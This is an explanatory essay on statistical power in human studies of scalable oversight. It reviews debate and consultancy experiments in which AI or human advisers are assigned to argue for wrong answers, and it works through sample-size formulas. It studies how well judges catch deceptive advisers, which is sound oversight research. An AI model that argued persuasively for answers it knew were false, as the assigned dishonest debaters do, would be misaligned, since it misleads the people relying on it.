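# Statistical power and sample size in human studies of scalable oversight

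## How oversight methods are tested on people, and what statistical power means

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Developers train today's language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. This method depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they cannot, training rewards answers that only sound right. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who led one of the main experiments in the field, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, which nobody can grade without understanding the science.

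Researchers have proposed various protocols, which are procedures for helping a person, called the judge, decide which answer is correct. In debate, two experts or AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of the judge. Whether this helps depends partly on the psychology of judges, and Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that only experiments on people could settle that part. They expected debate to amplify whatever the judge brings to it, leading to better answers if the judge can check facts and drops a bias once a debater exposes it, and to worse answers if the judge happily accepts biased arguments. They did not know which kind of judge most people would be. The AI systems of 2019 could not sustain a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters as well as the judge.

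That obstacle has gone, and in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. Their human experiments still needed 507 participants, because only people can show how people judge. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* again calls for human trials and adds that researchers should study the experimental design itself. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgments enter every stage of alignment training, yet their cognitive and social properties remain little examined.

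Experiments of this kind are expensive and tend to be small. A small experiment can easily miss a real benefit. An experiment's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a benefit if one exists.

### One session of debate, one of consultancy

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) is a good example of how these tests work, and later researchers adopted much of its procedure. Two debaters have the full text of a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. They debate a hard comprehension question with two possible answers, one of them right. The researchers assign the answers at random, so one debater has to defend the wrong one. The judge has not read the story and sees only the parts of it that the debaters quote.

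The judge opens by stating a probability for each answer. Both debaters then write opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, the first debater and the second debater take turns in that order. Each debater can write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlights genuine quotations, so the judge can rely on those, but everything else may be a lie. The judge can ask questions, say which point still needs proof, and post an updated probability that the debaters can see. The judge receives both speeches in a round together, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write and the delay would give them away.

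The judge decides when to stop, and then receives a score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and then stops at 90% scores about −0.25 if that answer is right and about −3.4 if it is wrong. Under this rule, judges get the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. The rule penalizes length because, given unlimited rounds, the debaters could reveal the entire story and the judge would know as much as they do.

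The score was meant to motivate the judges, who competed on a leaderboard. The main measure for comparing protocols is accuracy, which is cruder than the score. Accuracy is the share of judgments in which the judge ended up favoring the correct answer, and a judgment is one judge's decision on one question. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

In consultancy, the comparison protocol, one expert or AI system (the consultant) argues for a single answer. The researchers pick that answer at random, so it is right half the time. The judge still sees both answers, questions the consultant in alternating turns and stops when ready. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's character limits, which keeps the amount of argument and quotation per round equal to that of a debate. A judge who believes every consultant will be right half the time, so accuracy above 50% has to come from the judge's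 ability to tell honest consultants from dishonest ones.

Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, with a single untrustworthy adviser and a human who cannot check the advice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens it to the everyday situation of a user deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, think consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also measured how well their judges, which were AI models standing in for people, did with no help. "Debate works" can therefore mean that debate beats consultancy or that it beats no help, and a study large enough to settle one of these may be too small to settle the other.

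Some studies do not include a live exchange. In the debate study by Carro and colleagues, judges chose between the two statements, read a finished three-round transcript, and then chose again.

### Questions with known answers that the judge does not know

Oversight protocols are meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, but researchers can't test a protocol on such questions because they couldn't tell whether the judge was right. Irving and Askell proposed starting in domains where the experimenter knows the truth and the judge does not. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed a version of this called sandwiching, following a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The researchers choose a task on which an AI system does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers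 out of the system without expert help, and the experts check the result only at the end. Bowman and colleagues then simplified the design by using test questions with known answers, which removed the need for experts.

Many questions with known answers make bad test questions. Irving and Askell required that the false answer be plausible, since otherwise the honest side wins for uninteresting reasons. They also wanted the full argument to be too long for one debater to write out, and the judge to have something to check. A coin toss that both debaters saw and the judge did not fails this last test, because the judge learns nothing from hearing them assert heads or tails, however long they go on.

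The remaining requirement is an expertise gap, a difference in knowledge between the advisers and the judge. Hiding a text from the judge creates this gap very reliably. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran on invented stories, the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases. Bowman and colleagues instead gave participants five minutes with stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and in a second task they set specialised exam questions. The gap was missing for one person in each of the two groups of five, who did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions, 89% against 49% on the stories) and also beat the AI system. The researchers left both people out of the results, which removed a fifth of the participants.

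Carro and colleagues wrote questions about developments that most people have never followed, such as the synthesis of mirror-image biological molecules, and relied on the AI debaters' greater knowledge instead of hiding a text from the judges. Across their human experiments the judges averaged 48.5% before reading any argument, so the questions were hard enough. Kenton and colleagues give a reason to use this sort of test alongside hidden text: future AI systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and creativity as well as in information, and hiding a text imitates only the advantage in information.

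### Chance, error and power

In a hypothetical study, 100 judges work under debate and another 100 under consultancy. Each judge makes one judgment, on a question that no other judge receives. 80 judges choose correctly under debate and 70 do under consultancy, so the measured effect is 10 percentage points.

A second study with new judges would give somewhat different numbers even if the protocols stayed the same. If every judge under consultancy has exactly a 70% chance of being right, one group of 100 might produce 66 correct judgments and the next 75. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a proportion *p* among *n* independent judgments, it is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 4.6 percentage points for the consultancy group and 4.0 for the debate group. The difference between the groups is affected by chance variation in both, so its standard error is √(4.6² + 4.0²),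 or about 6.1 points.

Researchers use the standard error to calculate a confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured effect, which here gives a range of about −2 to +22 points. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The interval here includes both a large benefit from debate and slight harm.

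A significance test uses the same information to answer a yes-or-no question. If the two protocols were equally good, about one study in ten would show a gap of 10 points or more in either direction. This probability, about 0.1, is the p-value. Most researchers call a result significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, a threshold known as the significance level. The invented study's p-value is above that threshold, so the study has a null result, meaning that it found no statistically significant difference.

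A false positive is a significant result where no effect exists. At a significance level of 5%, it happens in one such study out of twenty. A false negative is a null result where an effect does exist, and its probability depends on the size of the effect and of the study. Power is one minus that probability, which is the chance of a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists.

Suppose the true accuracies are 80% and 70%. The invented study then measured the effect exactly right but still found no significant difference. With groups of 100, the measured gap must reach about 12 points to count as significant, so a study can detect a true gap of 10 only if chance widens the gap it measures. Its power is about 37%, which means that nearly two out of three such studies would miss a real and fairly large benefit. Groups of this size are realistic. In Carro and colleagues' main comparison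 of the two protocols, 92 people judged a debate and 80 judged a consultancy.

A recent experiment shows the same thing within a single dataset. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether four kinds of rhetorical trick pull judges towards the side that uses them. Across all four tricks, the shift was 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is clearly significant. The estimate for anchoring (giving undue weight to what the judge hears first) was larger, at 9.2 points, but its interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4. None of the four tricks was significant on its own. Far fewer people judged each one, so the standard errors were larger.

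Raising the power of the invented study from 37% to 80% would take about 290 judges per group. The 80% target is mostly a convention. Carro and colleagues planned their human experiments with a significance level of 5% and power of 80%, as do many psychology studies, but no theorem favours these numbers. Even when the true effect is as large as the researchers assumed, a study with 80% power misses it one time in five. If five teams each tested a protocol that works, with 80% power, the chance that all five would get a significant result is only about one in three.

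The convention also implies a judgment about which error is worse. Accepting a 5% risk of a false positive and a 20% risk of a false negative treats a false positive as roughly four times as bad. That has some appeal for oversight research, because Irving and Askell's main worry was that an experiment would approve a method that does not work. But they also expected negative results to be valuable, and perhaps easier to believe than positive ones, because supervision gets harder as AI systems improve. For negative results to be useful in this way, studies need high power. A study with 37% power will usually produce a null result even if debate works, so that result is a poor reason to abandon the method. Anyone who intends to act on null results should want more than 80% power.

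A power figure also applies only to a particular effect size. The study with 290 judges per group has 80% power to detect a rise from 70% to 80%, but only about 27% power to detect a rise from 70% to 75%.

### Judges, questions and judgments

The invented study had 200 judges, 200 questions and 200 judgments, so any of these could be called the sample size. In real studies the three numbers differ. Bowman and colleagues kept four judges per task and gave each of them the same 100 questions, so hundreds of judgments came from four people. Liu and colleagues had 369 judges make one judgment each, but the 68 dialogues the judges read came from only four detective stories. Michael and colleagues collected 413 judgments, with 19 participants taking turns as debaters and judges.

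The formula for the standard error assumes that judgments are independent, but using the same judges or stories repeatedly undermines this assumption. An unusually sharp judge raises the accuracy of every session they judge, and a story with a giveaway clue raises the accuracy of everyone who judges it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their tests assume independence and that the assumption is not strictly true, since they drew several questions from each story and ran several debates on some of the questions. As a result, 400 judgments from four people contain less information about judges in general than 400 judgments from 400 people. Similarly, having a large crowd judge four stories gives researchers little idea of how accurate judges would be on a fifth.

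## The reading-comprehension experiments: two null results, then two positive ones

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers ran four linked studies of debate on questions from the same collection. The two from 2022 produced null results. In the next two, debate beat consultancy by about ten percentage points, and the differences were statistically significant. A small sample can't explain the first study's null result, because that study had far more judgments than either of the studies with positive results.

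The questions come from QuALITY, a dataset that Richard Pang and colleagues built from texts of about 5,000 words, most of them science-fiction stories. The question writers had read the whole text and gave each question four possible answers. To find questions that were hard to answer quickly, Pang and colleagues gave some annotators unlimited time with the text and others only 45 seconds. On the hard part of the dataset, most of the hurried annotators chose a wrong answer, while those with unlimited time answered 89% of the questions correctly. All four debate studies used only two of the answers, the right one and a wrong one that earlier annotators had found tempting.

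### 2022: judges who could look at the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for one answer to each question. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, plus one to three supporting quotations from the story, called snippets, of up to 250 characters each. Every question had one argument for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. The writers did not reply to each other's arguments, so the debate had a single turn.

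The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had passed a reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer. While it ran, they could see the entire story and click on a snippet to go to its place in the text. They earned 15 cents per task plus 40 cents for a correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

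Parrish and colleagues compared three conditions: the story alone, the story with both sides' snippets, and the story with both snippets and arguments. Three workers judged each question in each condition. Workers moved between conditions during the study but never judged the same question twice.

The snippets improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. An appendix gives accuracy for three groups of questions, divided by how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Across the groups, accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, from 72.3% to 74.0% with the snippets added, and from 67.7% to 71.7% with both the snippets and the arguments added. In every group, accuracy was highest with the snippets but no arguments, and lowest with the story alone.

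A follow-up survey gives some idea of why. Of the 91 workers who answered, 51 said they had used the arguments. Another 21 had ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Workers who reported reading the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

Parrish and colleagues described the experiment as limited in scope and "not strong evidence" against debate in general. They suspected that independent arguments might be the problem, since much of a debate's value could come from one side pointing out flaws in the other's case.

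They tested that idea within months in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), paying professional writers to rebut the existing arguments. In a sample the researchers checked, 90% of the counter-arguments for right answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the argument they were meant to rebut.

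This time the researchers chose their judges much more strictly. They hired 32 of 144 applicants on a freelancing site, ran a pilot, and kept the 16 who had done best after seeing the story. Judges now had five minutes per judgment. They made one after the opening material and another after the rebuttals, while judges in the comparison condition saw only snippets. Judges in both conditions could look at the story.

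Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. Under the original payment scheme, a fully confident right answer earned 60 cents, a fully confident wrong answer lost 60 cents, and abstaining earned 15, so judges did best to abstain when they were less than about 60% sure. Judges were more confident than Parrish and colleagues had expected, and several said in a survey that they disliked looking indecisive. For later rounds, the researchers changed the payments to raise the threshold to 75%.

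Under the original scheme, judges who had read the arguments and counter-arguments chose correctly 72.2% of the time, incorrectly 20.7% of the time, and otherwise abstained. Judges with snippets alone chose correctly 74.8% of the time and incorrectly 17.5% of the time. Excluding abstentions, accuracy was 78% with the debate and 81% without it. Under the scheme that encouraged abstaining, accuracy was 83% both with and without the debate. An analysis of variance showed no significant effect of the arguments, the rebuttals or the payment scheme on accuracy.

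Parrish and colleagues concluded in their abstract that for reading-comprehension questions "debate is not a helpful format". In the paper's conclusion, they added that it might reduce accuracy when judges have little reason to abstain, although that difference was not significant either. They left open whether debate might help elsewhere, such as on highly technical tasks.

### 2023 and 2024: judges who could not

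Michael and colleagues withheld the story from the judge and used the open-ended, interactive procedure described earlier. Their debaters and judges, none of them crowdworkers, were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. The participants learned the right answer after each session and met regularly to review debates that had ended badly.

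Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and 74% of 96 consultancies with a human consultant (p = 0.04). The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for the consultancies. When GPT-4 played the debaters and consultants, judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats.

Part of the gap in the human comparison could come from who happened to be judging, because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but only developed consultancy in June, and the pool of participants changed in between. When they adjusted for differences between judges, the result remained significant, but only barely (p = 0.0487).

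In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the hidden story and the comparison with consultancy but replaced the human debaters with AI models. In the main human experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy, standing in for the judge, picked the most persuasive. Every debate had three rounds. The researchers capped total length at 900 words for both protocols, and software again verified the quotations.

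Khan and colleagues ran each protocol in a static and an interactive form. In the static form, the judge read a finished transcript; for static consultancy, another AI model had questioned the consultant in the judge's place. In the interactive form, the human judge could step in after each round. The 21 judges each worked through the same 47 questions over four weeks. The researchers rotated which protocol each judge used for each question, so that every question appeared about equally often under every protocol. The experiment produced 953 judgments.

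Accuracy was 88% for debate and 78% for consultancy. Debate's advantage was significant in the static form (p = 0.001) and barely significant in the interactive form (p = 0.048). Debate was equally accurate in both forms, so the weaker interactive result suggests that consultancy improved when judges could ask their own questions.

Judges who saw no transcript answered 60% of the questions correctly. That figure comes from a separate experiment with 24 other questions, so the 28-point gap between debate and no help partly depends on how similar the two sets of questions were.

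| Study | Judges | Judgments | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 194 crowdworkers | About 4,400 per condition in the released data | 90 seconds | Story alone 62.5–70.2%; with snippets 72.3–74.0%; with snippets and arguments 67.7–71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 16, selected from 32 | Not stated | 5 minutes | Snippets 74.8%; snippets, arguments and counter-arguments 72.2% (original payments, abstentions counted as not correct) |
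| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Drawn from 19 participants | 154 debates, 96 consultancies | Quotations only | Debate 84%; consultancy 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, main human experiment | 21, selected from 30 | 953 across four protocols | Quotations only | Debate 88%; consultancy 78% |

### How far sample size accounts for the reversal

The data that Parrish and colleagues released from their single-turn study contain 2,944 arguments, two for each of 1,472 questions. With three judges per question in each condition, that makes about 4,400 judgments per condition and 13,250 in total. The real number was higher, because the researchers held back the arguments about stories in QuALITY's private test set. By this count, their test of whether arguments help used about 8,800 judgments, roughly 35 times as many as Michael and colleagues' comparison of human debate with human consultancy.

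With so many judgments, even a small benefit should have been visible. About half the questions fall into one of the three groups in the appendix, which implies that accuracy was between two and three points lower with arguments than with snippets alone. If every judgment were independent, the 95% interval around that difference would be about ±1.9 points.

The judgments are not independent, since 194 people produced all of them and the questions concern only 112 stories. But suppose this repetition removed three quarters of the information, leaving the equivalent of 1,100 independent judgments per condition. The interval would still extend only about 3.7 points each way, which would allow for a benefit of a point or two at most and rule out a benefit of ten.

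The snippet results show that the experiment could detect a moderate improvement. Snippets raised accuracy by between 4.5 and 7.5 points over the story alone, with the same workers, questions and number of judgments. A shortage of judgments therefore doesn't explain why the arguments didn't help.

The two-turn null result is less secure because it comes from only 16 judges, however many questions they answered. Accuracy was 2.0 to 2.7 points lower with arguments in all four comparisons (before and after the rebuttals, under both payment schemes), but the same few people produced all four, so their agreement is weak evidence. The study could have missed a modest benefit. Most of the support for the null result comes from the much larger study before it, which had no rebuttals.

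Neither positive result came from an especially large sample. Michael and colleagues compared 250 sessions, which is not many for detecting a difference of ten points. Khan and colleagues had roughly 240 judgments per protocol, but unlike the other teams, they had already run seven smaller experiments on different questions, with 2,362 judgments in total. Accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% throughout, and debate came out ahead in every experiment that included both protocols. These were not strict replications, because the team was still trying out prompts and models. Still, a lucky draw of 47 questions would not explain why the same result appeared on several other sets.

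### Debate compared with what?

The most important difference between the null and positive results is probably what the experiments compared. The 2022 experiments tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations chosen by both sides. The 2023 and 2024 experiments tested whether two opposing advisers are better than one adviser who is wrong half the time.

In consultancy, if the consultant is defending the wrong answer, nobody will bring up the passage that refutes it. Khan and colleagues reviewed every judgment their judges got wrong and found that in 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues found the same cause in 52% of theirs. Adding an opponent fixes this, because the opponent has every reason to quote the refuting passage.

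The 2022 judges did not have this problem, because even in the comparison condition they saw snippets from both sides and so already had much of what an opponent provides. That comparison therefore tested only whether the arguments around the quotations helped, and it gave a null result. Compared with the story alone, snippets and arguments together raised accuracy by between two and four and a half points, so with that baseline the single-turn study could have reported a small gain from debate.

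Khan and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the 2022 comparison, but with AI judges. They gave GPT-4-Turbo transcripts with quotations only, arguments only, or both. It was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only. Adding arguments to the quotations made the debater on the wrong side more persuasive. People might respond differently, but Parrish and colleagues had found the same ordering with people. Although the main result of Khan and colleagues' paper is positive, the two sets of findings are compatible, because having both sides choose evidence helps the judge, and their commentary on it may add nothing or even do harm.

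Neither positive study tested human judges on debates with the arguments removed, so we can't determine from either how much of debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy came from the arguments and how much from the second set of quotations.

### Access to the story

Michael and colleagues suggested that the expertise gap was one reason they succeeded where the earlier studies had failed. A judge who can learn a lot by skimming the story may pay little attention to what the debaters wrote. Hiding the story forces the judge to rely on the debate. It is also closer to the situation that oversight research is meant to prepare for.

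The 2022 figures fit this. With 90 seconds and no help, judges were already right about two thirds of the time. The gap must have been narrower still in the two-turn study, where they had five minutes. The researchers had also kept the judges who did best when they could see the story, which may have favored strong readers who needed the arguments less.

The 2022 judges had about as much room to improve as the consultancy judges in the later studies. Their accuracy without arguments was about 73% to 75%, while the consultancy judges scored 74% and 78%. But the 2022 judges relied on the story and on quotations from both sides, which they could fall back on whenever an argument looked suspicious. The consultancy judges had only the claims and quotations of someone who might be lying.

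The time limit could also have made judges rush their reading. Two arguments of the maximum length, with an average number of full-length snippets, come to around 400 words, which take more than a minute and a half to read at an ordinary pace. The median judge in the single-turn study submitted an answer 57 seconds after starting the timer. In the pilot for the two-turn study, which had no time limit, the better judges took a median of 73 seconds on the opening material alone, before they could see the story.

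So many of the crowdworkers probably did not read everything in front of them. They were also paid by the task, which gave them an incentive to move on. Parrish and colleagues disliked how artificial the time limit was. But they had tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds with an earlier group of judges, and performance hardly changed. Giving judges five minutes in the second study did not produce a benefit either.

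None of the four studies varied access to the story while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do this fairly easily by showing everyone the same transcripts and letting some people see the story for 90 seconds, some for five minutes and some not at all. Until someone does, the expertise gap remains a plausible explanation that nobody has tested in isolation.

### More turns, better debaters, trained judges

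Michael and colleagues also pointed to the length of their debates and the judge's freedom to ask questions. If another round is always possible, a debater who lies has to expect a reply. In the 2022 studies, the exchange stopped after one argument or one rebuttal, so a debater could get away with a claim that further questioning would have exposed.

Their error analysis offers some support. Judges had decided after a single round in a quarter of the debates they got wrong. But this is only about six debates, and it would need to be compared with how often judges stopped that early and got the answer right.

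The results from Khan and colleagues cast doubt on both explanations. Judges were just as accurate in static debate as in interactive debate, so they do not need to ask questions for debate to beat consultancy. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions should let judges steer the debate toward whatever they are unsure about. Extra rounds did not help either, at least with AI judges, which were most accurate after one or two rounds. There is no equivalent test with people, because the human debates always had three rounds. A single round might have worked in 2022 if the judges had been unable to see the story.

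Debater skill did affect judges' accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiments. When they replaced GPT-4-Turbo with weaker models, human judges of debates were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, though the questions were again different. Even among the stronger debaters, the one with the right answer had made poor use of the evidence in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong.

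Bad writing is a less likely explanation for the 2022 null results. When Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments from one to ten, every category averaged above seven. They paid writers more for winning with a wrong answer because that was harder. The rate was 50 cents per judge instead of 10 in the single-turn study, and 75 instead of 20 in the two-turn study. This bonus could have encouraged better deception, but the raters scored arguments for wrong answers slightly lower than those for right ones, so it does not seem to have given wrong answers the better arguments. Unlike the later debaters, the 2022 writers could not develop a case over several rounds.

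The later judges also had more preparation. Michael and colleagues discussed mistakes with theirs. Khan and colleagues gave 30 people a week of training on easier questions with the answers revealed, followed by a week of harder questions without answers. They then kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and how clearly they explained their decisions. They did not select on accuracy, because it can't be measured when debate is used on questions with unknown answers. The remaining judges also spent an hour or two practicing how to express their confidence as a probability.

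Selecting judges carefully is not enough to make debate work, as the two-turn study found with its 16 judges. Practice doesn't seem to be enough either. The crowdworkers in the single-turn study received feedback after every question, and their accuracy rose by about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. But it rose by the same amount in all three conditions, so they got better at the task but not at using the arguments.

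Finally, the questions changed. In 2022 the researchers made sure that the wrong answer was tempting, but they did not restrict themselves to the hard part of QuALITY. Both later teams used only the hard part, left out questions that careful readers disagreed on, and favored ones that required more than a sentence or two of the story. Khan and colleagues also dropped any question that a careful reader had marked as ambiguous.

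This addresses a problem that Parrish and colleagues had noticed in their own material. Some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and a reasonable person could defend either answer. They suspected that these questions made reading comprehension an especially difficult test for debate. A good argument for the "wrong" answer to such a question may not be deceptive, but a judge who finds it convincing is still counted as mistaken.

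The later researchers changed all these things at once, which was a sensible way to find a setting where debate works but makes it hard to tell why the earlier settings had failed. It also means that the positive results apply to a fairly narrow case: invented stories, hidden from the judge, with verified quotations and clear answers. A later paper, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), moves beyond stories to claims about COVID-19, on which people often have strong opinions before they hear any argument. It too reports higher accuracy under debate than under consultancy, for every type of judge compared.

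## How many judgments a comparison of two protocols needs

In the human comparison by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 74% of consultancies. From that baseline, a study with 80% power needs about 101 judgments per protocol to detect a true gain of 15 percentage points from debate, 257 for a gain of 10, and 1,125 for a gain of 5. The comparisons of debate with consultancy described so far mostly had 80 to 240 judgments per protocol, which is roughly enough to detect a gain of 15 points but usually too few to detect a gain of 10.

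These numbers assume that judgments are independent, which they rarely are. More realistic calculations start from the independent case, which is short enough to work out by hand.

### Where the numbers come from

Suppose two protocols have true accuracies p₁ and p₂, and researchers collect n judgments under each. The standard error of the measured difference in accuracy is then √([p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)]/n).

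For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push the measured one below the line half the time, and power would be only 50%. Reaching 80% takes a margin of another 0.84 standard errors, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. So the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors, a rule that the statistician Andrew Gelman also uses in the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

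n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same formula for comparisons such as the pass rates of two exams. For a rise from 74% to 84%, the first term is 7.84, the bracket is 0.1924 + 0.1344 = 0.3268, and the denominator is 0.01. The result is 256, or 257 with less rounding.

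The first term depends on how much error the researchers will accept. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) lists the values for other standards, such as 2.58 in place of 1.96 for a 1% significance level, or 1.28 in place of 0.84 for 90% power. Going from 80% to 90% power halves the chance of a false negative and raises the requirement for a 10-point gain by about a third, from 257 to 344 judgments per group.

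The bracket reflects how noisy individual judgments are. p(1−p) is largest when accuracy is 50% and shrinks toward zero as accuracy approaches 100%. A 10-point gain therefore takes 385 judgments per group if accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but only 138 if it rises from 85% to 95%. Easier questions leave less room for improvement, however, so using them does not remove the need for many judgments. Michael and colleagues estimated that the best achievable accuracy on their questions was about 92.5%, only 18.5 points above consultancy, since the debaters thought some of the official answers were arguable or wrong. A protocol would have to achieve four fifths of that improvement for 101 judgments per group to be enough.

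Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many judgments, because the standard error must also be halved and it shrinks only with the square root of n. Going from a 10-point difference to a 5-point one multiplies the number by 4.4 rather than 4, because judgments at 79% accuracy vary slightly more than judgments at 84%. Detecting a gain of 2 points would take about 7,400 judgments per group, more than the roughly 4,400 in each condition of the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues.

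Other versions of the formula give slightly different sample sizes. To distinguish 70% from 80%, the version above requires 291 judgments per group, while the MRC CBU table *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives 295. *Multiplicity-Adjusted Sample Size Requirements* (Leon, 2004) gives 313 for the equivalent comparison of 20% with 30%, using a correction that makes the test more cautious. These differences matter much less than a wrong guess about the effect. A team that expects a 15-point gain and collects 101 judgments per group has only 42% power if the true gain is 10 points.

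A sensible guess at the effect size depends on what the protocol is compared with. Naqvi and colleagues report that in medical education, new teaching methods typically beat no teaching by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations, but two active methods often differ by only 0.1 to 0.3. Oversight experiments seem to follow the same pattern. Khan and colleagues measured 60% accuracy with no help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. If those were the true values, it would take 35 judgments per group to show that debate beats no help and 218 to show that it beats consultancy.

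### A design with 154 debates and 96 consultancies

If the true accuracies are 84% and 74%, the measured gap between groups the size of Michael and colleagues' has a standard error of about 5.4 points, so it must be a little over 10 points to be statistically significant. With a true gap of 10 points, the measured gap will fall below that threshold slightly more than half the time, so the design's power is about 46%.

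The 46% figure comes from putting their group sizes into the formula, not from their paper. It describes the design, not the probability that their finding is true. The design's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect it would detect with a stated power, is about 14.5 points at 80% power.

The uneven split between the groups explains a small part of the shortfall in power. With 125 sessions in each group, power would still have been only 50%. The larger problem is that the study had 250 sessions in total, and an evenly split study would need 514.

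Equal groups usually need the smallest total sample because the standard error depends mostly on the smaller group. If judgments are equally noisy under both protocols and one group is r times as large as the other, the total sample has to grow by a factor of (1+r)²/(4r) to maintain the same power. This is about 12% more for a 2:1 split and 33% more for 3:1. Jafari, Ayatollahi and Behboodian (2006) also found the 12% figure in simulations in *Sequential boundaries approach in clinical trials with unequal allocation ratios*. *Allocation of patients to treatment groups in a controlled clinical study* has an example with 100 patients and a treatment that raises survival from 50% to 80%. Power is 89% with an even split, 86% with a 66:34 split and 78% with a 75:25 split.

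A moderate imbalance does little harm, so researchers should not discard data to even out their groups. But adding judgments to only one group soon adds little power. With 96 consultancies, even an unlimited number of debates would have raised the power to detect a 10-point difference only to 61%. It also matters which group is larger, because judgments under consultancy are noisier (74% is closer to 50% than 84% is). With 154 consultancies and 96 debates, the power would have been 49%.

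### Does debate help more with stronger debaters?

Researchers often want to know both whether debate beats consultancy and whether its advantage holds or grows as the debaters improve, as it should if debate is to supervise systems more capable than today's. Michael and colleagues report some evidence that it does. When skilled human debaters replaced GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy.

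This claim concerns an interaction, meaning a difference between two differences. Debate's advantage was 10 points with humans and −2 points with GPT-4, so the estimated interaction is 12 points. That estimate includes chance variation from four measured accuracies. With 154, 96, 87 and 76 sessions in the four conditions, its standard error is about 8.3 points, and its 95% interval runs from −4 to 28. The trend may well be real, and the study's review of the judges' mistakes supports it, but the accuracy figures alone can't establish it. Detecting a 12-point interaction with 80% power would take about 1,440 sessions, and the study had 413.

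Debate's advantage was significant with human debaters and not with GPT-4, but this does not show that debater skill matters, so this calculation is still needed. The research-methods blog Data Colada lists inferring an interaction from such a pattern among the reasons why so many small studies appear to find interactions. In *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001) simulated trials in which a treatment worked equally well in two subgroups. Testing each subgroup separately suggested a difference between them in 7% to 66% of cases, depending on the trial, most often because the treatment was significant in only one subgroup. A direct test of the interaction wrongly found a difference in 5% of cases, which is the expected error rate.

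Detecting an interaction takes four times as many judgments as detecting a simple difference of the same size. Suppose a study has N judgments, each with standard deviation σ. A simple comparison splits them into two groups of N/2, and the standard error of the difference is 2σ/√N. An interaction splits them into four groups of N/4, and its standard error is 4σ/√N, which is twice as large. Standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many judgments.

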